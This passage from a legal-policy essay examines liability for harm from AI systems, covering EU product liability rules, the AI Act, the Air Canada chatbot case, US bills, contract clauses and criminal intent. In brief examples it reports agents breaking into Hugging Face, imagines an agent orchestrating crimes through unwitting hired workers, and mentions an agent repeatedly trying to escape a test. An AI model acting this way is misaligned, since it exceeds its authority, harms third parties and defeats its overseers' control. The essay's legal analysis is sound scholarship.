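American claimants can usually demand documents from the other side before a trial, but in much of Europe they have no such general right. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* notes that manufacturers' superior knowledge has long obstructed claims about sophisticated technology. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) responds with disclosure rules and presumptions in the claimant's favour. It covers products, including software, placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. An agent first sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure rules and no such presumptions.

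The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but she gets help at several points:

1. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
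2. If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If she still faces excessive difficulties, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, she need only show that a defect is likely, or a causal link, or both.

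The defendant can rebut each presumption. How much the last one helps claimants depends on the country and on what "likely" means. In Ireland, claimants in civil cases already win if their version is more likely than not, so the presumption adds little unless courts accept a lower probability. It could matter more in Germany, where claimants ordinarily have to convince the judge that their version is true.

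The disclosure rule also has a weakness, because it covers only evidence that the defendant has. A developer that never tested its agent on lump sums has no report to hand over. Keeping more records may increase what a company has to show a court.

The rules fail the family at an earlier stage, however, because the directive covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover a lost benefit or a lost tenancy. If losing the flat left the father with a diagnosed depression, the developer might have to pay for his treatment and for wages he lost while he was ill. It would still owe nothing under the directive for the missing benefit, because the illness did not cause that loss. The family would have to rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place.

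The directive would do much more for a hospital patient. Suppose an AI system recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and a nurse who has 30 other prescriptions to approve confirms it. The maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the nurse should have noticed, because the directive does not let a third party's act or omission reduce the maker's liability. National law may let the maker recover part of the money from the hospital, but that dispute would not involve the patient. When the court decides whether the system was defective, it must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a maker can easily foresee that nurses will be hurried. This is nearly the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, since the overseer's mistake no longer protects the company that built the system.

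A developer escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on the market or while it remained under the developer's control. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The developer of the benefits agent would fail this test, because anyone who ran 500 payslips with lump sums through the agent would have found the problem.

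The defence also doesn't apply merely because nobody can explain a network's weights, since people can discover a defect without being able to explain it. It would apply only if no available method could have revealed the defect. Better methods will therefore narrow the defence. If researchers show that a simple probe can detect when a model is unsure of its reading, developers will find it harder to argue that nobody could have known. The directive also lets member states remove the defence, though any new measure that does so must be limited to specific categories of products and justified in the public interest.

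The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as a set of common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over damage from AI systems. It could have covered deployers as well as developers, and losses that product liability leaves out. But according to its preamble, the law did not need to cover harm from a person's decision if the AI system had only advised her, because the harm could be traced to her. The family's stop might well have fallen under this exception, since the supervisor confirmed a recommendation. The drafters seem to have assumed that a human decision makes a case simple, but a court may still have to work out why the person lacked the means to decide well. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

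### What the AI Act requires of each party

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Its high-risk category covers systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, which would include the benefits agent. Three of its articles directly concern what an overseer can know.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | What it would probably mean in the benefits office |
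|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The developer | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the output, including the system's accuracy and known circumstances that affect it | The developer tells the office that the agent misreads 12 per cent of lump sums |
| 14 | The developer | A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system | The confidence score appears on the supervisor's screen |
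| 26 | The deployer | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitoring; keeping the system's logs | The manager lowers the quota or hires more staff |

The last entry is the least certain because Article 26 does not mention time. An inspector would have to argue that "support" includes enough time to read a file. That reading seems fair, because a trained supervisor with full authority but only 96 seconds is hardly better off than an untrained one.

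None of the three articles puts a duty on the supervisor herself. The developer has to make oversight possible and the office has to appoint someone who can do it, so under the Act her failure is first of all evidence about whether they met those duties. Her employment contract may still give her duties, and her employer can discipline her.

These articles do not yet apply to the benefits agent. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems like it, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until the duties apply, claimants cannot use a breach of them to trigger the presumption of a defect, although the new product liability rules start to apply almost a year before the first of those dates.

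### Blaming the system in court

A company might blame its AI system for harm the system caused, much as Air Canada did in a case decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family, and it told him he could apply for one after buying his ticket. According to another page on the same website, he could not. The airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own answers. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

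The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer, and the airline's own page contradicted it, so nobody needed to know how the chatbot worked. The family's payslip would serve the same purpose. A claimant would find it much harder to challenge a system that scores people for fraud risk, because there may be no document showing that the score is wrong.

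California has turned the tribunal's answer into a statute. Under AB 316, which has applied since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain available, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The statute therefore deals with Sparrow's version of the responsibility gap, which rests on the machine's autonomy, but not with Matthias's. A developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system would do, and that argument may defeat a claimant who has to prove negligence.

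Several American proposals would go further. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would class AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). American courts have begun to move in that direction without the act. Dickinson Wright cites a 2025 decision by a federal court in Florida that let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft bill in October 2026 to make it easier to sue developers over harm from AI. Illinois's SB 315 concerns independent audits, which would not compensate anyone but could find a fault before a claimant has to prove one.

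### Contracts that move the loss to the customer

While legislators discuss making developers pay, a major AI provider has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright, which does not name the provider.

A clause like that binds the benefits office, which signed the contract, but not the family. In the European Union, the directive prevents a developer from using any contract to limit what it owes an injured person. The clause matters when the office has paid the family and wants its money back from the developer, because it leaves the loss with the office, which knows less about the agent than the developer does.

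The office can sensibly agree to the clause in return for a lower fee only if it knows how large a risk it is accepting. Suppose the agent recommends 100 stops a day for 250 days a year, and the office has to pay 900 euros for each wrongful one. If the office believes one stop in a thousand is wrong, it will expect the clause to cost it 22,500 euros a year. If one in twenty is wrong, the true cost is 1,125,000 euros. The office would have learned from the developer's test results that something was wrong, but the clause removes part of the developer's reason to send them.

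The office can protect itself by asking for the results before it signs and by insisting that the clause not cover faults the developer knew about and didn't disclose. A small office may not have the bargaining power to do this. The U.S. Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), the text of the AI LEAD Act, has a separate title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which suggests that its sponsors do not trust bargaining to solve the problem.

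### Crimes that nobody intended

Serious crimes usually require a guilty mind, such as an intention to do harm or knowledge of the facts that make an act criminal. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but AI agents cannot be defendants. Unless somebody at OpenAI meant them to break in, nobody who could be prosecuted had the required intent.

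If a man gives an unsuspecting courier a sealed parcel of stolen phones to deliver, the law has long treated the courier as an innocent agent and the man as if he had delivered the parcel himself. A court using the same reasoning would convict someone who tells an AI agent to empty a stranger's bank account. The reasoning does not apply when a user gives an AI agent a lawful task and the agent commits a crime to complete it, because there is no guilty person to whom the law can attribute the agent's act.

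Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines an AI agent that plans a crime and hires people through online job platforms to carry out the physical parts. Each worker might know only that someone wants a van moved or a package collected. The user asked for something legal, the workers don't know about the crime, and the law does not recognize the agent as having a mind, so no one is guilty of the crime.

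Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where a risk is common knowledge, and intent-based offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. He would also make developers liable, regardless of fault, for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability for the workers seems the hardest to justify. The public takes a conviction to mean that a person did something blameworthy, and someone who moved a van for 40 euros may not have. Whether it is justified depends on how courts define common knowledge. If they define it narrowly, so that only a worker who ignored an obvious warning is guilty, the offence will be closer to recklessness than to strict liability.

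Companies pose a further difficulty because their knowledge is spread among many people. Courts may attribute guilt to a company based on what its employees do in the course of their work, or on the intentions of its senior officers. Suppose one engineer at an AI laboratory knows that an agent can break into servers, another knows that nobody has tested the isolation, and neither tells an executive. A rule based only on senior officers would then favour a laboratory where staff do not report problems to executives.

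Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts could use an AI system's conduct as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would treat how far the system directs its behaviour at a goal as a proxy for intent, how it predicts the results of its actions as a proxy for foresight, and what safety measures it has as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then draw a graph of how developers, deployers, users and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide culpability among the humans and organisations. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction and do not want to make the system a legal person.

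The safety measures are the strongest of the three because people chose them and left documents that may show why. In the benefits office, an agent that has a confidence score but no way to display it shows a good deal about its designer's priorities.

Prediction is a riskier guide because a court could take the low score as evidence that the developer could have foreseen the mistake. That is fair if the score was in an ordinary log file. But if the doubt existed only as a pattern in the network that nobody yet knew how to extract, the court would be unfairly attributing the agent's information to a person.

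The agent's apparent goals are even weaker evidence of human intent. An agent may repeatedly try to get out of a test even though all its engineers want it to stay in. Its persistence may show that its training rewarded the wrong thing, and a prosecutor could use that to argue that the developer was careless, but it does not show that anyone intended a break-in.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed a more direct approach that requires less than intent. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026 and described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to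 know, that its agent could hack.

Under the phrase "reason to know", a developer could not escape liability by declining to test what its agent can do, as FitzPatrick's account of culpable ignorance would suggest. The rule for operators is less clear, because recklessness is a state of mind and MeriTalk's description applies it to the agent. Hawley applied it to people, writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. Under his wording, a prosecutor would have to show what the user knew about the risk, and a user who trusted the developer's assurances might have a good defence.

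The bill covers only hacking, so it would not help a family that loses its benefits. It is also far from becoming law. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (18 November 2026), Crowell & Moring still lists it as a proposal, alongside Representative Lori Trahan's similar CLAIM Act, and expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the senators would have to reintroduce theirs.

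### Whether developers should pay regardless of fault

Hawley sums up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it". That describes strict liability, but under his bill with Murphy, a developer that had reasonable safeguards would not pay for what it broke. If a legislature adopted strict liability instead, victims would not have to prove what the developer ought to have known, which is the hardest part of their case.

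Like Calabresi's rule, strict liability gives developers a reason to look for faults, because they must pay for the harm whether or not they knew about the fault. A duty to disclose records works much better alongside such a rule, because companies then have less reason to avoid creating records.

A strict rule would make careful firms pay too, which is the obvious objection to it. Suppose the developer retrains the agent, which halves the mistakes on lump sums, and no reasonable developer would have done more. Each office is left with about 1.2 such mistakes a day, which cost families 270,000 euros a year. Under negligence, the families bear that loss, but a strict rule that covered lost income would shift it to the developer, which would probably add it to its fee. At 30 euros an hour, the agent saves each office only about 165,000 euros a year in wages. The office would then find that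 the agent costs more than it saves, as it already did when the families bore the loss.

The same example also shows how strict liability can go wrong. Human clerks make mistakes too, and families get nothing for those unless they can prove carelessness. If the law makes someone pay for every mistake by an AI agent but only for careless mistakes by a clerk, an office may go back to clerks even when the agent makes fewer mistakes. A fairer rule would make the office compensate every family whose payment it wrongly stops, whether a clerk or the agent made the mistake. The office could recover the money from the developer when the agent was at fault, and could not sign away that right. It would then have a reason to compare the agent with its clerks honestly, and would need the developer's test results to do so.

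Strict liability works only if the liable party can pay. Take a developer with 20 million euros in assets whose agents have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing 10 billion euros of damage. The expected damage is 10 million euros a year, but the developer can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is only 20,000 euros a year. A safeguard that costs a million euros a year and halves the risk would prevent five million euros of damage a year on average but save the developer only 10,000, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. The European directive allows member states to compensate victims through special schemes if the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

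Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand the safeguard. Insurers do this well when their customers suffer losses at different times, but an AI system can cause many losses at once, because 50 benefits offices that use the same agent share its faults. If a bad update made half of all payment stops wrongful for ten working days, 25,000 families would lose their payments and claims would total 22.5 million euros. An insurer also needs to estimate how likely such an event is, and for a new kind of agent it may have little evidence except the developer's own tests.

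Nuclear liability law is a precedent for handling the largest harms. The directive leaves out nuclear accidents that international conventions cover. Those conventions make the operator of a plant liable regardless of fault and require it to hold insurance up to a set amount, and some of them add public funds if that is not enough. Victims do not have to find out which valve failed or who designed it. Lawmakers creating a similar scheme for AI would first have to decide whether the operator is the developer or the office.
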